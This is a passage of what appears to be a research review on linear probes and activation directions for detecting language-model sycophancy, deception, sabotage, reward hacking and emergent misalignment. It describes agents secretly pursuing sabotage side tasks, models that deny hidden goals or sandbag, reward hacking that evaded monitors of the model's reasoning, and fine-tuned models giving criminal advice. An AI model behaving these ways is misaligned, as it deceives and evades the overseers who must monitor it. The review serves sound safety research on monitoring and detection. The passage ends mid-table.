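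In a control by Baez and colleagues, a probe told factual from opinion conversations with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 even when the model had not been sycophantic. A probe that separates factual from opinion sycophancy could therefore be detecting the type of conversation, so its success is not evidence of two kinds of sycophancy. Their transfer tests are a better control because each probe distinguishes responses where the model gave in from those where it stood firm within the same type of conversation.

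The same sycophantic behaviour can involve different mechanisms depending on how the user applies pressure. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked for the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that make a model abandon a correct answer. When the user named a wrong answer, much the same heads carried that opinion however the user phrased it. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the original answer. This difference in mechanism follows the form of the conversation and does not require a difference in motive.

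Jain and colleagues vary the motive directly by using three sycophantic personas. Every persona faced the same situations, which rules out the situation as an explanation for differences between them, but not the persona's wording. The 80 scenarios without personas, 20 of them neutral, remove that wording, but their situations differ by motive. The warmth scenarios have a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, the approval scenarios offer a social or career reward, and the conflict scenarios have a hostile counterpart. A probe can therefore tell the scenarios apart by recognising the situation.

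Testing the persona-trained probe on the new scenarios is a stricter control. Its accuracy was at or near chance (33%) until Jain and colleagues standardised each set of activations separately, which raised it to 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22. This transfer could come from the theme of warmth, reward or hostility that the personas and scenarios share. At layer 18, the directions for the same motive in the two settings had cosine similarities of only 0.08 to 0.12.

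Shapira and colleagues used a behavioural test to examine whether models agree in order to please the user. If they do, they should agree less when the user will never see the answer. Four frontier models were told either that the user would see the reply or that only a private grader would, and a separate check confirmed that they understood the difference. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. Claims attributed to experts or textbooks shifted them more than the user's own belief did. These results count against the idea that the models accept false claims because they are seeking approval as they answer, although training that rewarded agreement could still have produced the habit.

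## Probes built to cover several kinds of misbehaviour

A developer who is unsure whether sycophancy is one behaviour or several still needs a monitor that catches all of it, along with deception and sabotage. One general-purpose probe is the simplest option, but the best one Natarajan and colleagues found improved average AUROC by only 0.032 over their generic probe, even though every test was about deception. Other researchers have tried to widen coverage by limiting what a probe can use, training many narrow probes, or training on much more varied data.

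A probe that detects several kinds of misbehaviour is useful however the model represents them. But a probe trained on two kinds can detect both even if they have nothing in common, so its success doesn't show that the model represents them similarly. For each method, it therefore matters whether the detector was built using examples of the second kind.

### Axes from contrasting personas

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) starts from the idea that a model writes by simulating a character. If so, deceptive replies from very different settings may come from similar characters, and a probe that detects the character should transfer better than one that detects features of a particular dataset.

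They gave Llama-3.2-3B eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. They also included the ordinary assistant. Every persona answered the same ten questions about situations where someone might be tempted to leave something out, such as what to include in a project handoff when earlier problems reflect badly on the writer.

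For each persona p, Mahadik and Skapars averaged the layer-14 activations over the words of each reply and then over the questions to get one vector, v_p. They subtracted the mean persona vector from each v_p and computed the principal components. The first component, u₁, is the direction along which the personas differ most. A new reply with average activation z gets the score z·u₁.

The analysis does not use the labels, but the first component still put the deceptive personas at one end and the honest ones at the other, with the ordinary assistant near the honest end. The same procedure separated five sycophantic personas, such as a flatterer and a yes-man, from five candid ones, such as a critic and a blunt adviser. This is not very surprising, since the researchers picked the personas to be opposites. They also ran a harder test on five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets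 that they had not used to find the axes. The first component had some success as a detector on these datasets without further training.

Mahadik and Skapars then trained logistic-regression probes on at most the first three components and compared them with probes trained on the full activations. The component probes had a higher AUROC on most pairs in which the training and test data came from different datasets, with the largest gains where the full-activation probes had transferred badly. They had a lower AUROC on some pairs in which both came from the same dataset.

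Three components contain less information than the full activation, so the gain must come from what the projection removes. If the deceptive replies in one dataset happen to be longer, an ordinary probe can learn to detect length. A probe limited to the persona components can use length only as far as the personas differ in length. This also explains why the limited probe can do worse within a dataset, where a shortcut like length still works.

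Some of the test sets are very small. One sycophancy dataset has 22 test examples, 11 of each class, and at that size the AUROC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 0.13. So the general pattern is more trustworthy than the gain on any one pair.

The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups. Ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them, and the persona components improved transfer between the groups. The split fits the evidence that sycophancy is not a single behaviour, but it could also arise because three of the five datasets come from one benchmark, ELEPHANT. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the groups reflect different states of the model or the way they built the axis.

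They also built a unified axis from all 13 harmful personas and 12 harmless ones, using ten questions from each behaviour. Probes that used this axis transferred better than ordinary probes on many pairs from the combined set of ten datasets. The improvements were again mostly on pairs where ordinary probes did badly.

This is some evidence of a shared component, because the probe's weights were fitted only to deception data, so it must detect sycophancy through something that varies with both behaviours. However, sycophantic personas helped to determine which directions the probe could use. The harmful personas also share a manner, since spin doctors and flatterers both soften unwelcome facts, while whistleblowers and critics state them. A component for bluntness would therefore help the probe detect both behaviours, but it would also flag tactful replies that were honest.

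The positions of the persona vectors on the first unified component would also indicate whether deception and sycophancy mostly vary together. Suppose half the personas are harmless, at (0, 0), a quarter are deceptive, at (3, 0), and a quarter are sycophantic, at (0, 3). The first component is then (1, −1), which puts the deceptive and sycophantic personas at opposite ends and the harmless ones in the middle. If the deceptive and sycophantic personas are instead at (3, 1) and (3, −1), the first component is (1, 0), which puts both on the same side of the harmless ones. A probe with three components can't show this, because it can include a separate direction for each behaviour.

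In a stricter test, the researchers would find the axes using only deceptive and honest personas, train the probe on deception data and then score it on the sycophancy datasets. A high score would be much better evidence of a shared component, although they would still have to rule out bluntness as the explanation.

### Eighteen narrow probes

*Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* describes 18 linear indicator probes, each for one step in a misaligned thought process. The probes do not require different misbehaviours to have anything in common. They are trained on automatically generated multi-turn conversations that follow higher-level plans.

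The test conversations are meant to differ from that training data. Some contain misbehaviour that an automated system drew out of models, some come from established benchmarks, and some are ordinary and harmless. The AUROC of 0.935 across the five misbehaviours is about as good as that of a strong language model acting as a judge. The paper describes the false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations as low.

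How low each probe's false-alarm rate has to be depends on how a monitor combines the 18 scores. If any one probe can raise an alarm and each has a 1% false-alarm rate, the combined rate is about 17% if their errors are independent, and lower if the probes tend to give false alarms on the same conversations.

An AUROC of 0.935 is compatible with almost any way the model might represent the five misbehaviours. Eighteen probes could detect all five even if each misbehaviour had its own three or four indicators and shared none with the others. If the same probes do respond to both sabotage and deception, the overlap could come from how the indicator list was designed, since it allows one indicator to belong to several misbehaviours.

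Suppose one indicator, a plan to hide something, occurs in both sabotage and sycophancy. A researcher could train its probe only on sabotage conversations and test it on sycophantic ones. If the probe works, the model probably has a common representation of such plans, even if the two behaviours differ in other ways. The researcher could also train a classifier to identify the type of misbehaviour from the 18 scores. If it is still accurate in settings absent from its training data, the behaviours have distinguishable score profiles.

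### A large collection of falsehoods

*Telling FIBS*, a paper from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, is the most ambitious attempt at coverage so far. It trains probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a falsehood that the model should recognise as false. The paper sorts the conversations into 28 "families", but these differ in topic or format rather than in the kind of misbehaviour.

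About three quarters of the conversations extend an existing dataset with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The reply can be true or false whether or not the original answer was honest, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting an earlier lie. Most of the rest contain lies that various models produced in deception games, under pressure, or after a long conversation in which the assistant had behaved disreputably.

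Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI then tested whether these probes could detect sabotage in two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In both, an agent has an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to also complete a harmful or unrequested side task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and subtracted the probe's score for "Yes." from its score for "No."

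Every step from the agent's first move on the side task onwards counted as sabotage. Earlier steps in the same runs counted as harmless, as did all steps of honest runs. The earlier steps are a useful control because the agent has its secret instructions from the start, so a probe that detected only the instructions would flag those steps too.

The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language-model monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The difference was larger when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless steps. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. The researchers set these thresholds on the test data, so a monitor with a threshold fixed in advance might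 do worse.

The AUROC on SHADE-Arena rose as Hollinsworth and colleagues increased the training set from about 3,000 conversations to 153,000, and it was still rising at the largest size. Results were much worse on the smallest models, where the wording of the question could change the AUROC by as much as 0.33, compared with at most 0.06 on the larger Qwen models. For BashArena, where long runs produced false alarms, they used a more pointed question that mentions a "hidden side task".

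A probe trained only on deception can detect sabotage, at least when the agent has to answer an inserted question about it. This is useful to a developer, but it is limited evidence about whether the model represents deception and sabotage differently, because an agent that has committed sabotage may lie in its answer, and the probe may be detecting only that lie.

The subtraction makes it particularly hard to tell whether sabotage itself resembles deception. Suppose a linear probe gives 2 to a false answer and −2 to a true one, and that having committed sabotage adds s to either score. After sabotage, "No." is false and scores 2 + s, while "Yes." is true and scores −2 + s. The difference is 4 for any value of s. If sabotage did move the activations along the deception direction, this measure would cancel the movement. (The cancellation need not be exact for the probes that are not linear.)

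A researcher could test whether a deception probe also responds to sabotage by having the agent make an unrelated statement, such as the name of a file it opened earlier. The statement would be true in half the cases and false in the other half, both after sabotage and after the same actions taken with the user's permission. A probe that detects only lying would respond only to whether the statement was true. If true statements also had higher raw scores after sabotage than after permitted actions, sabotage and deception would probably share a component.

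A probe's design can also affect its score. *Telling FIBS* compares averaged linear probes with three more flexible designs, including a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the final exchange. On Kimi K3's sabotage, the linear probes, with about 43,000 parameters in total, scored 0.89, and the transformer, with 8.1 million, scored 0.98. On the other larger models, all four designs scored within 0.05 of one another.

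A flexible probe is a good choice for a monitor, but it is poorly suited to learning about representations because it can detect several kinds of misbehaviour that don't share a direction. For example, it can detect kinds with opposite directions, such as (3, 0) and (−3, 0), by flagging any large positive or negative value of the first entry. It could even contain a separate detector for each of many unrelated kinds. The 0.89 is therefore better evidence of a common direction than the 0.98, though neither score can show whether that direction represents sabotage or lying about it.

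A probe that detects misbehaviour by looking for lies also depends on what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on eight model organisms that deny having a hidden goal, seven of them made by Cooney and colleagues. In five of the eight, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. The lowest was 0.63, for a model trained to underperform in mathematics, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation already included an example of the underperformance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the example, the model may not believe it has the goal. If so, a lie probe would miss sandbagging whenever the model does not represent its denial as false, but a probe for sandbagging itself might still catch it.

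These results are much better than those of Cooney and colleagues, who concluded that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about a model's beliefs. But on these organisms, the flexible probe did no better than a simple comparison of how likely the model was to admit or deny lying (median AUROC 0.908 versus 0.913). At least for hidden goals, then, the probe adds little information beyond the model's output probabilities.

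Few of the training conversations resemble the long agent runs that developers want to monitor. FAR.AI's follow-up, *SynthDeception* (2026), is an entirely synthetic dataset of more realistic agent scenarios in several domains. FAR.AI trains new probes on it and tests them on both deception and sabotage. It also uses the dataset to test the existing FIBS probes on models of different sizes. Training on such scenarios should make a monitor more practical, but it could make it harder to study how deception and sabotage are related. As with concealed hacks, separating the two would require data that includes agents that admit sabotage and agents that lie about work they did not sabotage.

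### A probe for reward hacking alone

Some probes built to detect one kind of misbehaviour may also detect others. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a difference-of-means direction computed from simple synthetic code examples. Probes for this signal caught reward hacking that monitors reading the model's written reasoning had missed, and they generalised well beyond their training data.

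Goodfire also searched internet text for the passages that activate the direction most strongly. One describes computer makers who design machines to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Another describes an image-conversion system that cheated by hiding information in a signal too faint to notice. Neither is about an agent cheating on a coding task, so the direction seems to represent something more general than that.

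However, the second passage involves both gaming a measure and concealing something, and Goodfire associates the signal with avoiding detection as well as with cheating. The signal may therefore share a component with deception. In its summary, Goodfire reports generalisation only for reward hacking and lists no test on sycophancy or on lies that don't conceal a hack. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the probes are specific to reward hacking.

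Four kinds of agent run would help to test whether a direction is specific to reward hacking: honest work, an admitted hack, a concealed hack and a lie about honest work. Such a direction should score both hacks high and the lie low. If the lie also scores high, the direction probably includes something common to reward hacking and deception. If only the concealed hack scores high, the probe may depend on the combination of the two.

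Reward hacking is a broad category, which creates another problem. Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of runs across three open-weight models and three benchmarks for agents. The typical cases it describes include evaluation awareness, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory. A probe might do well on such data partly by detecting evaluation awareness. Honest runs in which the model mentions the test would be a good control.

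### Three behaviours in one experiment

Bajwa and Poesio compare deception, sycophancy and high-stakes conversations in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same five probes for each. High stakes is a property of the situation rather than a kind of misbehaviour. The probes combine logistic regression or difference of means with different rules for pooling tokens. Using the same probes throughout avoids a problem with comparing results from different teams, where a difference between two behaviours can come from how each team built its probes.

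| Behaviour | Layer used (of 32) | Best AUROC on held-out examples | Best AUROC on unfamiliar data | Best probe on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 0.722 | logistic regression, mean pooling |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.996 | 0.774 | logistic regression, mean pooling |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.976 | 0.879 | difference of means, last token |

No design was best for all three behaviours, so a single probe for several behaviours has to compromise on the layer, the pooling rule or both. The persona axes come from a single layer, while the FIBS probes avoid part of the problem by using six layers.

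The choice of probe can affect results as much as the choice of behaviour. On unfamiliar deception data, logistic regression scored 0.722 with mean pooling but only 0.571 with the last token. Difference of means scored 0.696 with the last token. Testing only last-token logistic regression would have made deception look barely detectable, although the same design was among the three best for sycophancy.

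The choice of test data had an even larger effect. The AUROC of 0.722 for deception combines two datasets. In one, as in the training data, the same reply is honest or deceptive depending on the system prompt, and the best probe reached 0.992. In the other, the same character answers the same question either honestly or deceptively, and the best probe reached 0.706. That gap is wider than any gap between the three behaviours in the table, so the table can't be used to rank how clearly the model represents each behaviour.

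The high score for sycophancy may also come from detecting agreement with the user. Sycophantic replies in this data always agree, and so do 29% of the candid training replies, because the user is right. A probe that detected only agreement would rank every sycophantic reply above the 71% of candid replies that disagree and level with the other 29%, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. If the unfamiliar data, which consists of sums, has a similar mix, the best probe's 0.879 is barely higher than a probe for agreement would score. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not check for this shortcut. Scoring sycophantic replies against only the candid replies that agree with the user would test for it.

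Bajwa and Poesio report results for each probe only on the behaviour it was trained to detect. All the probes read the same model, so testing every probe on all three behaviours would take little extra work, provided the researchers refitted the probes at common layers. High stakes would be a valuable control. If a deception probe detected sycophancy but reacted just as strongly to high-stakes conversations that contained no misbehaviour, its success on sycophancy might reflect something as general as how serious a conversation sounds.

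## Whether narrowly fine-tuned models share one misalignment direction

The case for a single general-purpose probe would be stronger if every kind of bad training changed a model in the same way. Researchers can check this by producing emergent misalignment from many unrelated sets of bad examples and comparing the resulting models. In a typical case from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user who needed money quickly asked for ten ideas. The ordinary GPT-4o suggested freelance work and selling valuables. After fine-tuning on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

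The original demonstration used about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the effect largely disappears when the same code is presented as material for a security course. The model therefore seems to learn something about the intent behind the examples, which could be the same whether they concern code, cars or medicine. The rate of misalignment also depends heavily on the questions. In the original demonstration, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to a broader set of 48.

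### How researchers extract a direction

In June 2025 Soligo, Turner and colleagues set out a method that several later studies follow. They asked a fine-tuned model open questions and had a language model score each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted a reply as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, using the coherence threshold to exclude gibberish. At each layer, they then subtracted the mean activation for aligned replies from the mean for misaligned replies to get a difference-of-means direction.

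Both averages come from the same fine-tuned model, so anything that fine-tuning adds equally to every reply cancels out. Other researchers run the original model and the fine-tuned model on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. That difference contains everything the fine-tuning changed, whether or not it relates to misalignment.

To test a direction, researchers can remove it from a model's activations and count the misaligned answers again. If r is the direction scaled to length 1, they replace each activation x with

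x − (x·r)r

For example, removing r = (0, 1) turns an activation of (4, 3) into (4, 0).

### The case for a shared direction

Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-14B by training adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that leave the original weights unchanged. They extracted a direction from a model trained on bad medical advice and removed it from one trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, which reduced the sports model's share of misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5%. The sports model had 336 adapters and the medical model had nine much smaller ones, so the direction carried over despite differences in training method and topic. When they added a direction of this kind to the original chat model, up to half of its answers became misaligned.

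The directions from models trained on different datasets also looked similar. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, report that the cosine similarities in Soligo and colleagues' work were mostly above 0.8.

Nadaf found similar convergence using a different method, which measured how far three published models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice had shifted from the original Qwen2.5-14B. An index of how much the three shifts share a direction was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. But random adapters are untrained, so they may lack changes that any fine-tuning causes. Models fine-tuned on good advice about the same three subjects would be a stricter baseline.

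*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that weight updates from different narrow tasks also have high cosine similarity, and that a model that blends the weights of two misaligned models is still harmful. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* suggests that the updates converge because general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution for training to find than misbehaviour only on the training topic.

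### A misaligned persona

OpenAI looked for the source of the change with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. One feature became notably more active in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on wrong answers than after fine-tuning on correct ones. In ordinary text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, so OpenAI calls it a misaligned persona.

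Adding this direction to the original model produced misaligned replies, and subtracting it from fine-tuned models reduced them. The reduction was almost complete in the model trained on insecure code but less complete in the one trained on bad legal information, so fine-tuning probably changes more than this one persona. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examines the features whose activity falls most after training on bad advice.

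The persona may exist before any bad training. Nadaf had the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B read the same replies after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. The resulting four-dimensional subspaces for four subjects, including coding, had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. Random subspaces are too weak a baseline, because contrasts in writing style overlapped even more across subjects, at 0.80. Any instruction may produce much the same change in every subject. But the persona and style subspaces were mostly distinct from each other, so style doesn't explain the whole result.

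*Intrinsic Guardrails*, by Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, reports that the arrangement of personality traits in a model's activations, including evil and sycophancy, stays highly stable after narrow fine-tuning. This fits the idea that training moves a model within an existing arrangement of traits.

Li and colleagues dispute the persona explanation. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's reply tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Models that were only told to be evil showed no consistent pattern. The finding counts against a wholesale change of character, but a persona that becomes more active on some prompts than on others could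 also produce it.

### Different directions with the same effect

Soligo and colleagues also found a complication in their own results. The simplest adapter they used changes the output of one part of a layer from Wx to

Wx + b(a·x)

where x is the input, W holds the original weights, and training chooses the vectors a and b. This adapter can only add a multiple of b, so b acts as a steering vector whose strength varies from token to token. One such adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment. Yet b had a cosine of only 0.04 with the difference-of-means direction at the same layer, which also causes misalignment. Random directions in this model would typically give about 0.01.

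One possible explanation is that b contains the misalignment direction along with a lot of noise. Soligo and colleagues found that removing the difference-of-means direction from b reduced misalignment by 30%, while removing it from the residual stream at the same layer reduced misalignment by 76%. Another possibility is that the two vectors lead to the same state later in the model. When they steered with each vector separately, the resulting changes in later layers had a cosine similarity of up to 0.42.

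Two fine-tuned models could therefore have unrelated directions at one layer and still misbehave through a common mechanism in later layers. A low cosine similarity between the directions is weak evidence on its own against a common mechanism, and much of the case against a shared direction relies on low cosine similarities.

The same experiments also found components of misalignment specific to one topic, as well as general ones. In a model with nine adapters, two seemed specific to misaligned medical replies, and six seemed to deal with misalignment in general. Soligo and colleagues also computed directions from replies about gender, medicine or money alone. These directions had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general direction, but steering with the gender direction could make all the model's misaligned replies sexist. They caution that the gender direction may just combine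 general misalignment with the topic of gender.

### When the training data changes format

Medical, financial and sports advice all have the same format, in which a user asks what to do and the assistant recommends something. Li and colleagues tested whether the convergence depends on it. These are the cosines between directions from pairs of fine-tuned models, averaged over layers:

| Original model | Training data compared | Cosine |
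|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and the odd tastes rewritten as code | −0.12 |

Content seems to matter less than format in these comparisons. The directions for bad medical advice and a fondness for bad music are more alike than the directions for two versions of the same medical advice.

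Part of the difference could come from the replies used to compute the directions. If a model trained on code often puts code into its misaligned replies, a direction computed by comparing them with its aligned replies will also capture the difference between code and prose. Two models with the same misalignment would then seem to have separate directions. Leaving out replies that contain code would test this.

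Li and colleagues' removal experiment is harder to explain that way. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time, which fell to 1.30% when the researchers removed its own direction. When they instead removed the direction found in the insecure-code model, the rate rose to 15.28%. Removing a random direction at the same layer would show whether the rise is related to the code model's misalignment. Either way, a developer couldn't rely on a direction from one misaligned model to repair another.

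### Three clusters in one model family

In an October 2025 draft, Hunter compared steering vectors from six misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The models were trained on financial advice, sports advice, medical advice (two models, from different researchers), malicious examples, and helpful answers full of profanity. The two medical vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85, and the finance and sports vectors 0.75. The profanity and malicious vectors were less alike, at 0.41. Cosines between these groups were near zero or negative, and the lowest reported was −0.24, between medical advice and profanity.

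The draft contradicts itself about what the vectors have in common. A passage in its introduction attributes 60% to 80% of their similarity to a dominant shared component and the rest to parts specific to each domain, but the later tests and the conclusion support three independent mechanisms. The largest principal component of the six vectors, which accounts for 48.5% of their variance, at first suggested a shared structure. But it mostly captures how the vectors differ, because the medical vectors lie at one end and the profanity and malicious vectors at the other.

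Profanity is an unusual case because Hunter's profanity-trained models were verbally aggressive but mostly still gave helpful information, so a judge could mark them down for their tone. The cosines could also have been lowered because Hunter took each vector from the layer where it worked best, which varied slightly between models, and used a single training run for most conditions. The two medical vectors agree, which suggests that at least that direction is reproducible.

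Vectors with low cosine similarity can still affect the same behaviour. Hunter reports that the profanity and malicious vectors were 57% to 64% effective at steering the advice models, but that the advice vectors were only 12% to 15% effective at steering the profanity and malicious models. This asymmetry is hard to interpret because a different group trained the advice models, and the two groups' training data differed in more than the kind of misbehaviour.

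### Harm that stays narrow

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) found separate directions in models whose training data contained nothing objectionable. One of their datasets covers animal breeding, where choosing animals by sex is normal. After training on it, four models gave misaligned answers to 29% to 51% of questions about gender equality among people, up from at most 3.4%. Another dataset contains recommendations to share or keep research data, and models trained on it recommended the same for private user data. The last dataset describes dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from high cliffs, and training on it weakened the models' advice on physical safety.

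Bakman and colleagues used Soligo and colleagues' method to extract a direction for each dataset. The three directions were nearly at right angles to one another, averaged over layers. They concluded that the models had not learned one shared "evilness" vector.

That conclusion holds for these models but does not contradict the results on emergent misalignment. At most 2% of the models' answers to the standard emergent misalignment questions were misaligned, so there was little general misalignment for a shared direction to represent. Each direction also came from replies about its own subject. A misaligned reply about hiring may prefer men, and one about an app may recommend keeping user data, so even a common disregard for people's interests could be hard to detect in the difference between averages. Soligo and colleagues used replies to the same general questions throughout, which makes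 similar directions more likely.

The study gives a plausible explanation of why the harm spreads where it does. Questions from the training and test subjects had similar activations before training, and fine-tuning shifted those activations in similar ways. When Bakman and colleagues made the training questions' activations less like those of the test questions during fine-tuning, misalignment fell in most settings. Li and colleagues' finding about distance fits this explanation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also reports moderate to high overlap between the shifts on training prompts and those on test prompts. How broadly misaligned a model looks may therefore depend partly on how close the test questions are to its training data.

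### Shared attention heads

Models with similar misalignment directions may still compute them differently. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for common components in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B trained on medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original model, then measured how far this moved its activations towards the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction.

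Of the 368 heads they ranked in each model, three were in the top five for all three models. If every head had an equal chance of reaching the top five, even one such match would be very unlikely. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output:

| Training data | Misaligned answers, unmodified | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
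|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. When the researchers gave one model the outputs of another model's shared heads, doing so recovered on average 59% to 119% of those heads' effect on the model's preference for misaligned replies.

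This is good evidence that the three models share part of the mechanism behind their misalignment. However, the final tests used only nine prompts, and the researchers computed the directions only from the medical model's replies. The three models also had the same starting weights and advice format, so an insecure-code model would have been a harder test. Many misaligned answers remained after the replacement, particularly in the medical model, so these heads can't be the whole mechanism.

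### Behaviour and activations across 24 traits

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied a much wider range of training targets. They induced 24 traits, one at a time, in three models and measured how each of the others changed. The traits included sycophancy, power-seeking, self-preservation, honesty and care for the user. Besides fine-tuning, they used system prompts, examples in the prompt, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for showing the trait.

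A factor analysis of 19 traits found three clusters that account for about half of the variance in behaviour. The first combines sycophancy with narcissism, power-seeking, risk-taking and claims of superintelligence. The second has agreeableness and care for the user at one end and punitiveness and spite at the other. The third combines honesty and humility with cooperation and rule-based ethics. The clusters were similar in all three models, but the side effects of inducing a trait depended on the method. Side effects from fine-tuning had a rank correlation of 0.71 with those from fine-tuning other models, but 0.42 with those from reinforcement learning on the same model.

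The researchers also checked whether such clusters appear in activations, using an earlier version of the dataset and a different model, Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not been through chat training. They fine-tuned it separately on each of 24 traits and measured the average shift in its activations on 50 neutral prompts.

All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosines, from 0.09 to 0.84. The shifts shared a common component, which Hunter and colleagues call a drift axis, that made up 52% of the average shift's length. If the remaining parts were unrelated, two average shifts would have a cosine of about 0.52² = 0.27. A positive cosine between two fine-tuned models' shifts is therefore no evidence of shared misalignment, since even training on desirable traits produced positive cosines here.

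After the researchers removed the drift axis, traits that the behavioural analysis predicted would be opposites were still no more opposed than random pairs (p = 0.68). Of the six behavioural factors in the earlier dataset, only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict. The activation shifts fell into five groups that only partly matched the behavioural ones.

The model may still represent these clusters internally despite the mismatch. Neutral prompts may give it nothing to be spiteful or caring about, so the relevant activations might hardly change. The mismatch shows that researchers can't infer how traits are related from average shifts on neutral text. The comparison doesn't directly test the three clusters in the newer data.

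The drift can resemble misalignment. In the newer experiments on Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning on other traits tended to make the model refuse fewer harmful requests and show less concern for the user. Across all 24 traits, the model's drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the chat model and its base version. Some of the shared effect of different bad datasets may therefore be a partial loss of chat training. That can't explain all emergent misalignment, because OpenAI found that fine-tuning on correct answers did not cause it.

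### Traces of the training topic

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject also leaves traces of that subject in a model's activations on other text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models' activations on the first five tokens of unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning. In a model trained on risky financial advice, the average difference corresponded to words such as "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers added this difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks and doubling returns.

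The study covered 33 fine-tuned models, including ones trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces left by fine-tuning, which suggests that they come from training only on examples about one topic.

Drift and topic traces can distort a comparison in opposite ways. Let the four entries of an activation represent drift, medicine, finance and misalignment:

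| Shift in the medical model | Shift in the financial model | Misalignment | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 3, 0) | none | 0.64 |
| (0, 3, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 3, 2) | identical | 0.31 |

The harmless pair looks more alike than the misaligned pair. Subtracting a model's aligned replies from its misaligned ones removes the drift, but it removes the topic only if the topic is equally present in both kinds of reply.

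A trace of the fine-tuning topic can even be mistaken for misalignment. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small models on insecure code and used the average activation shift from the original model as the misalignment direction. The paper counted replies to 115 non-coding questions as misaligned if they contained code or referred to insecure programming. Subtracting the direction cut the number of such replies from 70 to 32 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. This measure counts a harmless answer with stray code as misaligned, so the direction may mostly represent a habit of writing code.

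Syed's control was a model fine-tuned on secure code. The same method separated its activations from the original model's no better than chance, with an effect size of exactly zero. This is surprising because Zolfaghari's probes could almost perfectly distinguish copies of a model fine-tuned on arbitrary data. One would expect an effect size of exactly zero if the secure-code training had not changed the activations at all, in which case the control would provide little evidence.

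Syed also translated directions from one model family to another. Six of the 12 translated directions substantially reduced stray code, but each of the six failed at least one comparison with random or other control directions. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that different model families share a direction.

### How the results fit together

Most of the disagreement comes from what each study compared:

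| Study | Fine-tuned models | What the researchers subtracted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues | general misalignment from bad advice | aligned from misaligned replies to the same general questions | similar directions |
| Li and colleagues | general misalignment from advice, odd tastes or code | aligned from misaligned replies | similar within conversational formats, not between conversation and code |
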